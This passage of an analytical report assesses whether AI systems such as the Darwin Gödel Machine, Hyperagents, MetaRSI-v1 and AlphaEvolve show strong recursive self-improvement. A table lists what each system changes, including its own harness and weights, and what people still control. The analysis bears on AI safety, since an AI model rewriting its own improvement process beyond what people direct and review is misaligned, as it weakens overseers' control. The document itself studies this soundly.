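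Strong self-improvement also has to continue over several rounds. To show that gains in the ability to improve grow over time, Chen and colleagues would require a series of swap tests, with a larger advantage each time. They list two studies that partly meet this standard. One applied the improvers from three successive rounds to the same model, and the other applied those from rounds zero to four to the same starting agent. Both reported better results from the updated improvers, but neither stated that the budgets were equal. Some programs have therefore probably improved their own improvers more than once, but the evidence is weaker than for a single step.

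The table applies the four criteria to each system. "Not tested" means that the evidence described above includes no direct test.

| System | What gets changed | Better improver? | Strength of feedback | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | Probably, but no swap test | Gains last longer than with a fixed modifier | Choose the tests and selection rules |
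| AIDE² | The inner agent's harness | Inconclusive | No clear gain from the new outer agent | Build the outer agent and choose the tasks |
| Hyperagents | Its harness, including the part that rewrites it | Yes, on a new task | A head start, but similar final scores | Write the selection and scoring rules |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Its harness, training data and some weights | Yes, in one swap test | Larger gains that still fade | Control the final tests and release rule |
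| AlphaEvolve | Programs that help to train its models | Not tested | 1 per cent less training time from one improvement | Choose the problems and tests |
| Anthropic's staff with Claude | Potentially everything, including the next model | Not tested | Unknown | Direct and review the work |

MetaRSI-v1 has the best claim to strong self-improvement by the first two criteria, since it changes its own model and has produced a better improver. It looks much weaker by the third, because its gains shrink in every round. AlphaEvolve's profile is almost the opposite, since it does not change its own code but has made a small, measurable difference to the training of one of the world's leading models.

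Anthropic is the hardest case to classify because it is further from autonomy than any of the experimental systems, yet it can replace the whole model and use each new model to help build the next. It would rank last in the table on autonomy, but it deserves the most attention from anyone who wants to know how fast AI will improve. They would need to know how much each new model speeds up research, and Anthropic has not published that figure.
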